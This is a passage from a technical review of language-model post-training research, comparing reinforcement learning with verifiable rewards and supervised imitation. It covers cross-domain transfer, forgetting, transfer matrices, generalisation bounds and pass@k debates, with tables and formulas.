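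The sixth reinforcement-learning model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, is an exception. Its score fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on following instructions and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval. This exception is important because the model also gained the most on AIME 2024, rising from 10.7 to 57.0. The other five gained much less on AIME, so some of them may have kept their skills because training changed them little. The controlled experiment is better evidence that reinforcement learning preserves other skills, because its RLVR copy gained nearly as much on the two AIME tests as DAPO-Qwen-32B and lost nothing elsewhere.

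### Why learning from its own answers may change a model less

Huan and colleagues propose an explanation based on which model wrote the training text. In RLVR, the model wrote the correct solution itself, so it already gave that solution a reasonable probability, and small adjustments can make it more likely. In SFT, another model wrote the solution, which contains phrases and habits that the learner would rarely have produced. Training penalises the learner for giving any word in the solution a low probability, whether or not the word matters to the mathematics. A habit picked up this way, such as writing "Wait" and starting again, can then appear in tasks where it does harm.

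In one example, each copy had to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. The imitating copy went back and forth over the instructions for thousands of tokens and never wrote the email. The RLVR copy repeated the request and wrote a normal email but left the brackets off the title.

The team measured how far each copy had moved from the base model in two ways. The first is KL divergence, which compares two models' probabilities for the next token. If p(x) is the probability that one model gives to token x and q(x) is the other's, then:

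KL divergence = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and the result is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose the base model considers two words equally likely. A trained model that gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent has a KL divergence of about 0.08 from it, and one that gives them 90 and 10 per cent has about 0.37. On MATH-500, Huan and colleagues report 0.084 for the RLVR copy and 0.372 for the copy that imitated direct answers. On instruction-following prompts, the figures were 0.019 and 0.283.

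The second measure is how far the model's internal representations shift during training. Each layer represents a text as a long list of numbers. The team used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which these lists vary most, averaged each model's position along them over all layers, and measured the distance between the averages before and after training. On mathematics, the average moved 8.5 units for the RLVR copy and 19.2 for the copy that imitated long thinking.

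On the non-reasoning tasks, however, those two copies moved almost equally far (36.9 and 38.2 units), while their average scores were 53 and 21 per cent. Movement inside the model, at least by this measure, therefore cannot explain the largest difference in their performance. KL divergence fits the results better, but it measures changes in wording, which would also be large if the model had only adopted a different style.

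The learning rate, which scales each change to the parameters, was also 50 times higher for SFT than for RLVR. Some of the extra movement might disappear with a lower rate, but equal rates would not have made the comparison fair either, because the two methods calculate their changes differently.

In the version of the paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues attribute transfer more specifically to on-policy training, meaning training on text the model has just produced. They report that it helps whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning. On this account, imitation does harm when the examples come from another source, and a developer might keep the benefits of supervised training by correcting the model's own attempts.

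### Eighteen models and their bases

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested only models trained by reinforcement learning, the more favourable half of the contrast. They compared 18 open models with the models they were trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had been trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

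Results varied widely around both averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse in their own domain, so they had no gain to transfer. Outside the trained domains, three models lost more than 23 points each and one gained 24. Without these four, the average change is −0.3.

The extreme results also look like problems with answer format. One model trained on code and mathematics fell from 64.2 to 7.1 per cent at judging whether a table supports a statement, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. Another rose from 0.5 to 76.8 per cent on a set of easy programming problems, a gain unlikely to come from better programming alone.

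The second part of the study is a better test of causation. Hu and colleagues used RLVR to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The table shows results on eight of the 16 benchmarks, in per cent.

| Test | Starting model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
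|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (easy programming) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| TabFact (checking tables) | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

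Training on mathematics raised scores on most of the programming tests and left the law score unchanged. The finance score fell by 7 points, this copy's largest loss on any test. It also fell in the other two copies, and most in the one trained on knowledge, so the cause was not specific to mathematics. The loss may come from this kind of training in general or from how the models answered the questions.

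Hu and colleagues think gains carry over when two domains require similar steps. They had one commercial model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step as planning, calculating, checking and so on. The mix of steps in mathematics was closer to the mix in programming than to the mix in knowledge-intensive subjects. Their explanation resembles the theory of identical elements, with types of step as the elements. It does not fit every result. The mix for code was furthest from the mix for knowledge, yet training on code lowered scores on knowledge tests slightly less than training on mathematics did.

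### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies began with models at different stages of training. Huan and colleagues used a raw base model, which still had a lot to learn about answering questions. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded raw models. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had already been trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and scored 84.2 per cent on MATH-500 before the experiment. Huan's base model is nine times larger but scored 60.4 per cent. Hu's model had already learned to reason step by step and present a final answer, so mathematics training could not produce those gains again.

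Hu and colleagues partly tested this explanation by repeating the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which can follow instructions but had not had that reasoning training. Its scores outside mathematics rose by a statistically significant 1.41 points on average, whereas the first model's fell by 1.81. Most of the improvement came from a few tests, such as MedQA, where the score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 per cent. The forty thousand mathematics problems contain very little medicine, so the training probably helped the model use knowledge it already had.

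The results also depend on how each team averaged its scores, and each team's method favours its own conclusion. Hu and colleagues give every question equal weight, so a benchmark with 5,000 questions counts ten times as much as one with 500. Weighting each benchmark equally turns the small model's change outside mathematics into a gain of about 0.5 points. Huan's index gives tests equal weight but uses relative gains, which exaggerate improvements from low starting scores.

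The two sets of tests also overlap little. Huan's has no law or finance, and Hu's has no planning or instruction-following. The results agree fairly well where the tests overlap. Scores on LiveCodeBench improved after mathematics training in both studies, by 10.9 and 2.8 points. Medical scores changed little, with a gain of 2.6 points on Huan's health-care exams and changes of −2.8 and +2.0 on Hu's two medical tests.

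Model size could explain some of the difference, but neither study isolates its effect. Hu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models within four families and saw no sign that larger ones transferred better, though one family used different base models at different sizes. The largest model in either study has 32 billion parameters. The strongest commercial systems are probably far larger, and they resemble Hu's starting model more than Huan's in having had extensive post-training.

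In a longer run, Hu and colleagues saved the model every 100 steps. Between steps 100 and 1,200, its gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 to 4.7 points, and its loss outside mathematics grew from 0.3 to 1.5. These small but steady losses suggest that reinforcement learning slows forgetting but does not prevent it.

### When reinforcement learning forgets and imitation transfers

Later work mostly supports a difference between the two methods, but transfer also depends on the target domain. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares models trained only on mathematics and finds that both methods reduce performance on non-reasoning tasks, though reinforcement learning reduces it less. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods across languages instead of subjects, using a 3-billion-parameter model, and also finds an advantage for reinforcement learning.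 *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) finds that mathematics, code and science benefit readily from training in other domains, while logic puzzles and tables benefit little.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating Huan's study in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained the same Qwen base model on the same mathematics problems, then repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that already follows instructions. Reinforcement learning improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. The effect on other domains therefore depends heavily on the model, and results from one model family don't reliably predict results from another.

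Imitation also gave mixed results. The Qwen copy trained by SFT scored higher on graduate science than the copies trained by reinforcement learning, while the Gemma copy trained by SFT got worse on everything outside mathematics. Cheng and colleagues point out that another Qwen model had written the examples, so they were closer to what the Qwen copy would have produced. This fits the idea that imitation does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own output.

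Cheng and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of reinforcement learning that treats answering as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out, and assumes that training mainly changes the choice. Suppose a base model answers legal questions by recalling a similar case 50 per cent of the time, applying a rule step by step 30 per cent of the time, and estimating 20 per cent of the time. If training on mathematics rewards the last two strategies equally, then in the limiting case of the mathematical model, recall disappears and the other two keep their ratio, so the trained model applies rules 60 per cent of the time and estimates 40 per cent of the time. Its chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30 to 60 per cent on questions that need a rule, but falls from 50 per cent to zero on questions that need a remembered case.

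In the same theory, SFT strengthens only the strategies that the teacher demonstrated. If every example applied a rule, the model would also stop estimating. Reinforcement learning therefore usually keeps more of the base model's range of strategies than SFT does, but it can still suppress one that another domain needs. The theory relies on strong simplifications, including a fixed internal description of each question. It explains how the same training could help one model and harm another, because the two may have preferred different strategies before training.

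An experiment within mathematics shows that training a model to imitate one-sided examples can go badly wrong. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) created false statements by deleting conditions from theorems. For instance, deleting "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves a false claim, with 2 as the counterexample. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 1,000 solutions to these counterexample problems, then used RLVR on about 3,500 more problems. They also tested whether the model could recognise 347 true theorems.

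The base model recognised 27 per cent of the true theorems. After SFT it recognised none, because it had learned to produce a counterexample to everything. RLVR raised the figure to 65 per cent, although it too trained only on false statements. RLVR worked this well only when the reward depended entirely on refuting the statement. When the reward also gave partial credit, the model became just as good at finding counterexamples but recognised only 34 per cent of the true theorems, so the design of the reward can matter as much as the choice between imitation and reinforcement.

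The collapse to zero was also partly due to how the model answered. When Zouak and colleagues asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the SFT model still got 21 per cent right, compared with 36 for the base model. Mixing true and false statements in the SFT examples might have prevented much of the damage, but the experiment did not try this.

*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2026) also uses mixing to counter the loss of general ability in models trained by RLVR. Its method brings other tasks back into training and gives more weight to skills that are lagging or unstable. In tests on two models that handle images and text, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method preserved general abilities and improved reasoning.

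## Post-training across many domains

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning beyond mathematics, to programming, science, tool use and conversation, so they need to know which domains help one another and which interfere with one another. A transfer matrix is a table that shows this. An experimenter trains a separate copy of the same model on each domain, then tests every copy on every domain. Each row is a training domain and each column is a test domain. The diagonal cells show how much each copy improved in its own domain, and the other cells show transfer to other domains.

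### A transfer matrix for five domains

Wu, Yang and colleagues built such matrices for two Qwen3 models that could already follow instructions, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion (*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, 2026). They used RLVR to train five copies of each model, one each for mathematics, science, programming, following detailed instructions, and using software tools. The table gives some of the larger model's scores, in per cent.

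| Trained on | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | IFBench (instructions) | BFCL v3 (tool use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 14.6 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 25.9 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics | 39.9 | 52.4 | 46.1 | 26.5 | 58.2 |
| Science | 19.1 | 52.5 | 46.2 | 26.5 | 58.8 |
| Programming | 16.2 | 46.3 | 50.9 | 25.7 | 57.8 |
| Instructions | 15.8 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 42.8 | 57.7 |
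| Tool use | 16.6 | 46.6 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 64.9 |

Training in one domain left most scores in other domains close to where they started, and only two of the twenty cross-domain gains exceeded 2 points. Both were between mathematics and science. Training on mathematics raised the science score by 6.4 points, almost as much as training on science did. Training on science raised the mathematics score by 4.5 points, far less than the 25.3 points gained by training on mathematics.

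Small differences in the mathematics column mean little, because each AIME exam has only 30 problems. For example, the copy of the smaller model trained on programming lost 1.9 points on the 2025 exam and gained 3.0 on the 2026 exam. As a rough check on which results repeat, Wu and colleagues trained a second set of copies with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Training on mathematics improved science scores in both sets on both models. Training on science improved mathematics scores in both sets on the larger model, but on the smaller model the average gain over the two exams was 2.8 points with ordinary training and about zero with LoRA.

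The smaller model had the largest loss. Training it on instructions cut its tool-use score from 63.9 to 54.1 per cent, or to 52.5 per cent with LoRA. The larger model lost less than 2 points with or without LoRA. Training on tool use had almost no effect on how well either model followed instructions.

Wu and colleagues conclude that mathematics, science and programming reinforce one another, while instruction following and tool use are separate. The scores support this for mathematics and science but give little support for including programming. Training on mathematics raised programming scores by at most 1 point on either model, less than in Huan's or Hu's experiments.

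### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Unlike a test score, a generalisation bound covers new problems from the same source as those in the test. It is a mathematical guarantee, at a chosen confidence level such as 95 per cent, that the model's average accuracy on those new problems is at least a certain figure. It does not guarantee a correct answer to any particular problem.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful bounds for a 4-billion-parameter model by making the change that training causes extremely small. They first trained a model with RLVR in the usual way. They then trained a second copy to imitate it while adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. For mathematics, the whole change fits into 7,726 bits, or less than a kilobyte. So small a change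 can't store the answers to the 456,285 training problems, so a high score on those problems must mostly come from something that also works on new ones. The main part of the formula is:

guaranteed accuracy ≈ accuracy on the training problems − √(0.69 × bits ÷ (2 × number of problems))

For mathematics, the square root is 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points. Allowing for the use of only a sample of the problems and a limited number of answers to each raises the total deduction to about 11 points. Across four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was still 9 to 51 points above the base model's.

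This guarantee holds only while the problems come from the same source. A developer who trains on mathematics and wants a bound for law has to collect legal questions with known answers and test the model on them. The deduction is then smaller, about 2.4 points with 4,096 questions and 64 answers to each, because the size of the change no longer matters. But the bound is then little more than a careful test with a margin of error, and it does not extend to medicine.

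Zhu and colleagues calculated such bounds for training on one domain and testing on another, using every pairing of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. In nine of the twelve pairings, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's measured accuracy. Training on mathematics raised the guaranteed accuracy above the base model's in all three other domains, with the largest improvement, 25.9 points, on general knowledge. The worst result came from training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed accuracy was 4.0 points below the base model's, though the deduction for uncertainty may account for more than half of that gap. Accuracy on database queries was also hard to improve by training on other domains, none of which brought the guaranteed accuracy up to 13 per cent.

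The way the tests marked answers could explain part of this pattern. The general-knowledge test accepted an answer only if the model put it in a mathematical box and it matched the reference exactly, and the mathematics training rewarded the same kind of box. The database task used different markers and let the model query the database over several turns. The base model got only about 4 per cent of these tasks right, and the copy trained on them got about 64. Such a large jump suggests that much of the difficulty was in the procedure, which mathematics problems do not teach. A bound on a score doesn't show whether the improvement was in reasoning or in presentation.

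### Why mathematics transfers well in one study and badly in another

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mathematics. They trained models on 1,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, science, questions about tables, and "simulation" (working out a program's output or input without running it). Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for mathematics. Overall, tables were among the most helpful domains to train on and mathematics was the least helpful.

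Yang and colleagues suggest that models such as Qwen3 have already had so much mathematics and code in pretraining that more of it only sharpens an existing skill. This is plausible for their experiment, but it can't be a general rule, because the other two studies also used Qwen models and training on mathematics helped those models in other domains. The studies also differ in the amount of training and the tasks tested. Yang's test tasks include tables and logic grids, while the clearest gains from mathematics in Wu's study were in science, where many questions need calculation.

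Low starting scores are a problem here too. Yang's main Qwen model scored 13.7 per cent on one set of table questions before training and 54.5 per cent after training on a mixture of domains. On two simulation tests, it rose from 15 per cent to about 36 per cent. Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to give answers in the required form. If so, a domain whose answers have a similar form to the target's would appear to transfer well.

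Together, the three studies do not support a single ranking of domains by how widely training in them transfers. Each matrix covers one starting model, one set of training problems and one set of tests.

### What two domains have to share

The theory of identical elements can explain unequal transfer. If graduate science questions mostly need calculation and careful steps, mathematics training can supply nearly everything that science training would. Competition mathematics needs many tricks that never come up in science, so science training helps only a little with mathematics. This explanation fits the matrix well, but it was proposed after the results were known.

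A shared method helped more than a shared topic in Goudarzi's experiment, which was a better test because it fixed both beforehand. But the experiment covered only mathematics, and none of the matrices separates method from topic across whole domains.

Researchers can also measure overlap inside the model without naming any elements. Training on a domain moves the parameters in some direction, and two such directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues found a cosine of 0.051 between mathematics and science and 0.008 between mathematics and programming. For every pair that included instructions or tool use, it was within about 0.002 of zero. These values are all small, but two random directions in a space with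 so many dimensions would usually be even closer to a right angle. The order of the pairs also agrees with the matrix, with mathematics and science closest in both.

However, the cosine is symmetric, so it cannot explain why mathematics helps science more than science helps mathematics. It can also miss interference between domains. On the smaller model, training on instructions and training on tool use changed the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions, yet training on instructions lowered tool-use performance by nearly 10 points. Perhaps both domains depend on the same habit, such as how to begin a reply, but need different versions of it.

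Overall, the results favour the theory of identical elements over that of formal discipline. Programming is as rigorous as mathematics, but training on it produced almost no improvement in the other four domains in Wu's study.

### Between checkable and open-ended tasks

A program can check answers in all the domains so far, but not in most conversation. For open-ended requests, developers use a reward model, a separate model trained on human preferences to score whole responses. The two kinds of training are hard to compare because they usually differ in both the prompts and the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied these separately. Each run used 5,000 prompts and started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw base model. The "web" prompts are questions with known answers, drawn from many subjects but mainly the sciences. The two conversation tests measure how often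 a judge model preferred the trained model's response to a reference model's. Scores are in per cent.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
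| Web | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics and programming scores rose by similar amounts regardless of the prompts or reward. A model trained on chat, without reference answers, nearly matched one trained on mathematics. Conversation improved after every kind of training, but much more with a reward model and open-ended prompts. Replacing the answer check with a reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when training on mathematics problems, but 12.7 when training on web questions, where responses can differ more in quality apart from the final answer.

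The same pattern appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower conversation scores but still scored the chat-trained model well ahead.

Several details suggest that the base model already had most of the skill and that almost any reinforcement learning made it usable, so this result does not prove that conversation teaches mathematics. A thousand chat prompts were enough to raise HumanEval to 83.5 per cent, and using more did not help. Yin and colleagues checked whether the mathematics gain came only from better formatting. Correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer accounted for 1.8 per cent of the base model's responses on MATH-500, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to about 20 per cent after training. They report no such check for programming, where the gain was three times as large. The chat prompts also cover many subjects, and a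 reward model may give correct answers higher scores, so the chat training included some reasoning practice.

When Yin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the same base model to imitate 5,000 written conversations, its MATH-500 score fell from 71.6 to 46.2 per cent. This agrees with Huan's results on imitation.

The order of training also matters. Training first on mathematics with an answer check and then on chat with a reward model gave the smaller model 83.2 per cent on MATH-500, its highest score on that test in the study, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval. In the reverse order, its AlpacaEval score was 61.2 after the chat stage and fell to 52.2 after the mathematics stage. Training on a mixture of both kinds of prompt with one reward model gave 78.6 on MATH-500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval.

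### Mixing domains and choosing the next one

If some domains help each other, a developer who trains on all of them together can give those domains a smaller share of the training data. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of their five domains. It scored 47.2 per cent on AIME 2026, compared with 39.9 for the copy trained only on mathematics, even though it saw fewer mathematics problems (25,800 instead of 38,400). The mixed run was longer overall, at 800 steps instead of 300, so it included plenty of training on the other domains. On following instructions, where no other domain helped, the mixed model scored 37.9 per cent, compared with 42.8 for the copy trained only on that domain. On the 4-billion-parameter model, mixed training caused no loss on two tests outside the five domains, one of factual recall and one of reasoning over long documents.

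The shares in that mixture were fixed before training began. Yang and colleagues instead designed a curriculum (a rule for choosing what to train on next) that measures transfer during training. It keeps two running scores for each domain.

One score measures how much the model can currently learn from a domain. The model attempts each problem four times. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, the algorithm has nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The model learns most from problems with some successes and some failures, so a domain with many of them scores highly.

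The other score measures whether a step in one domain is likely to help the rest. Let g be the gradient for the chosen domain, the list of numbers giving how fast its training error would rise as each parameter increased, and let gⱼ be the same list for another domain j. Training moves the parameters a small distance η against g, and then:

error on j after the step ≈ error on j before − η (g · gⱼ)

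If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g · gⱼ is positive and the error on j falls too. The curriculum stores a compressed running average of each domain's gradient and calculates the average cosine between that gradient and those of the other domains. It then rescales the results so that the domain that helps the others most scores near 1 and the one that helps least scores near 0.

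The curriculum gives learning a weight of 0.2 and transfer a weight of 0.8. Suppose science scores 1.5 for learning and 0.4 for transfer, while tables score 0.5 and 1. The combined scores are 0.62 for science and 0.90 for tables. The curriculum converts these scores into probabilities, so with only these two domains it would choose tables about 58 per cent of the time. A curriculum based only on learning would choose science about 76 per cent of the time. The real runs showed a similar difference, with a learning-only curriculum spending about half its time on science while the transfer-based one moved towards tables. The real rule also gives a small bonus to rarely sampled domains.

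The next table gives average accuracy over the six domains, in per cent, from three runs of each method.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 22.2 |
| Even mixture | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Curriculum based on learning only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| Curriculum based on learning and transfer | 33.9 | 31.3 |

Measuring transfer raised scores 2.1 points above the even mixture's on both models and added less than 1 per cent to the training time. That gain is small next to the 14 and 7 points that the even mixture had gained. On the Qwen model, about two-fifths of the 2.1 points came from logic, nearly all of it from one type of puzzle on which the even mixture's results varied widely between runs.

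The gradient measure is also incomplete. Mathematics and programming ranked as the least useful domains, with gradients that often pointed slightly away from those of the other domains. But training on mathematics alone had improved simulation, and the curriculum slightly improved average scores in mathematics and programming for both models, even though it spent less time on them. The formula holds only for one small step, and gains can build up over many steps in ways it does not predict.

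On the largest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters, the curriculum scored 45.4 per cent and the even mixture 43.2, in a single run of each. Much larger models have had more training in every domain, so a matrix measured on a small model may not apply to them. A curriculum of this kind takes its measurements from the model being trained rather than a smaller one, but nobody has yet shown that it still outperforms an even mixture on much larger models.

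## Whether post-training creates reasoning or brings out what pretraining left

In Yin's experiment, training on a thousand chat prompts raised a base model's programming score by 25 points, which suggests that the model could already program and needed only a little training to show it. If RLVR usually works this way, general reasoning comes mainly from pretraining, and formal problems only bring it out. But formal training is itself a source of reasoning if RLVR can build abilities that the base model lacked. Pretraining data also contains formal material, such as the mathematics and code in Olmo 3's data, so even if reasoning does come mainly from pretraining, that would not prove that training on broad text is enough.

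### What pass@k measures

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem in a share p of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5 per cent of single attempts. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95^64, or about 4 per cent, so pass@64 is about 96 per cent. If RLVR raises single-attempt accuracy to 50 per cent, the model becomes far more useful, but the base model could already solve the problem. A better sign of a new ability is a problem that the trained model solves and the base model never does, however many attempts it is given.

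Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one correct attempt. If 2 of 256 attempts are correct, for example, pass@128 is about 75 per cent. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

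### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR on mathematics. The RLVR models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and for mathematics problems with images.

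They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives its scores in per cent.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
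| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 training steps, single-attempt accuracy on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose 3 points and pass@256 fell more than 4. Each step used 128 problems, so the model went through the training set almost 29 times, and this repetition may explain some of the later drop. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and the models trained with three of them scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on new problems. The experiment therefore supports the claim that base models catch up with trained models when given many attempts more strongly than the claim that they overtake them.

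The same study found that imitation can extend the range of problems a model can solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed. So model size alone does not explain the limit on RLVR.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, so a high score can be weak evidence of reasoning when a model is allowed many attempts per problem.

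In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RLVR model that lost other skills in Huan's audit. The base model caught up given enough attempts when only answers counted, but when the reasoning counted too, the RLVR model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. The RLVR model showed no improvement on Minerva.

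An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand, but the model may still have favoured the writing style that RLVR encourages.

Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky guesses. They removed AIME problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model could sometimes answer without any working, then read its correct solutions to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems. Base models also caught up in programming, where guessing is much harder because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Guessing therefore inflates scores on short-answer mathematics but can't explain the whole pattern.

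Another possibility is that most RLVR runs are too short. The ProRL method (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and includes steps to keep its answers varied. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this extended what the model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the released ProRL models, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some questions. Of 3,404 questions, the second version solved 48 that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Chance can change the result on a very hard question in either direction, but it would not produce nearly four losses for every gain. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time with one attempt and the base model 12 per cent, yet both solved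 every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other sets, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tried. Longer training seems to add some solutions, mostly outside mathematics, but in this comparison it lost more than it added.

### Problems the base model never solves

If every attempt at a problem fails, RLVR has no better attempt to reinforce. Sun and colleagues looked for a way around this with puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by a strip of coloured marks. They turned the game into an invented programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the factory must recognise strips that contain a given pattern of colours.

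A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. Rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed helped at first, but the rate of complete solutions stayed below 0.01 per cent. Researchers then started with partial rewards and switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved less than 1 per cent of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly and eventually reached nearly 100 per cent.

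The base model's 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02 per cent, so training did not just make an existing habit more frequent. But the model could already pass some of the test cases, so it had some relevant ability before training. If its new skill resembled those in Sun's related experiments on simulated bouncing balls, it would also have limits. In those experiments, trained models coped with harder versions of a task and with combinations of practised skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different approach.

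Partial credit does not always help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a graph-search task that the base model never solved, and all four learned nothing. Two of them tried to give credit for individual steps, but they judged a step by whether attempts continuing from it succeeded, and no attempt did. Sun's test cases, by contrast, could reward a partly correct program. All four methods worked on an easier version of the graph-search task, which the base model solved about 20 per cent of the time.

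*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a threshold between learning something new and strengthening what the model already does. In its small artificial world, RLVR discovers a new action only if enough groups of attempts are likely to contain a success. Suppose a base model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. It would usually score zero at pass@256, which allows 256 attempts. But a training run with 10,000 groups of 16 attempts would contain about 16 successful groups, which might be enough to learn from. A zero at pass@256 therefore doesn't show that the base model can't produce the solution.

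Small improvements in existing skills can also make a new kind of problem solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of success shrinks quickly as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95 per cent, the model succeeds about 8 per cent of the time. None of the steps is new, but the model can now sometimes solve a problem it almost never solved before. Much of the dispute therefore depends on what counts as a new ability.

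### Improvement under random rewards

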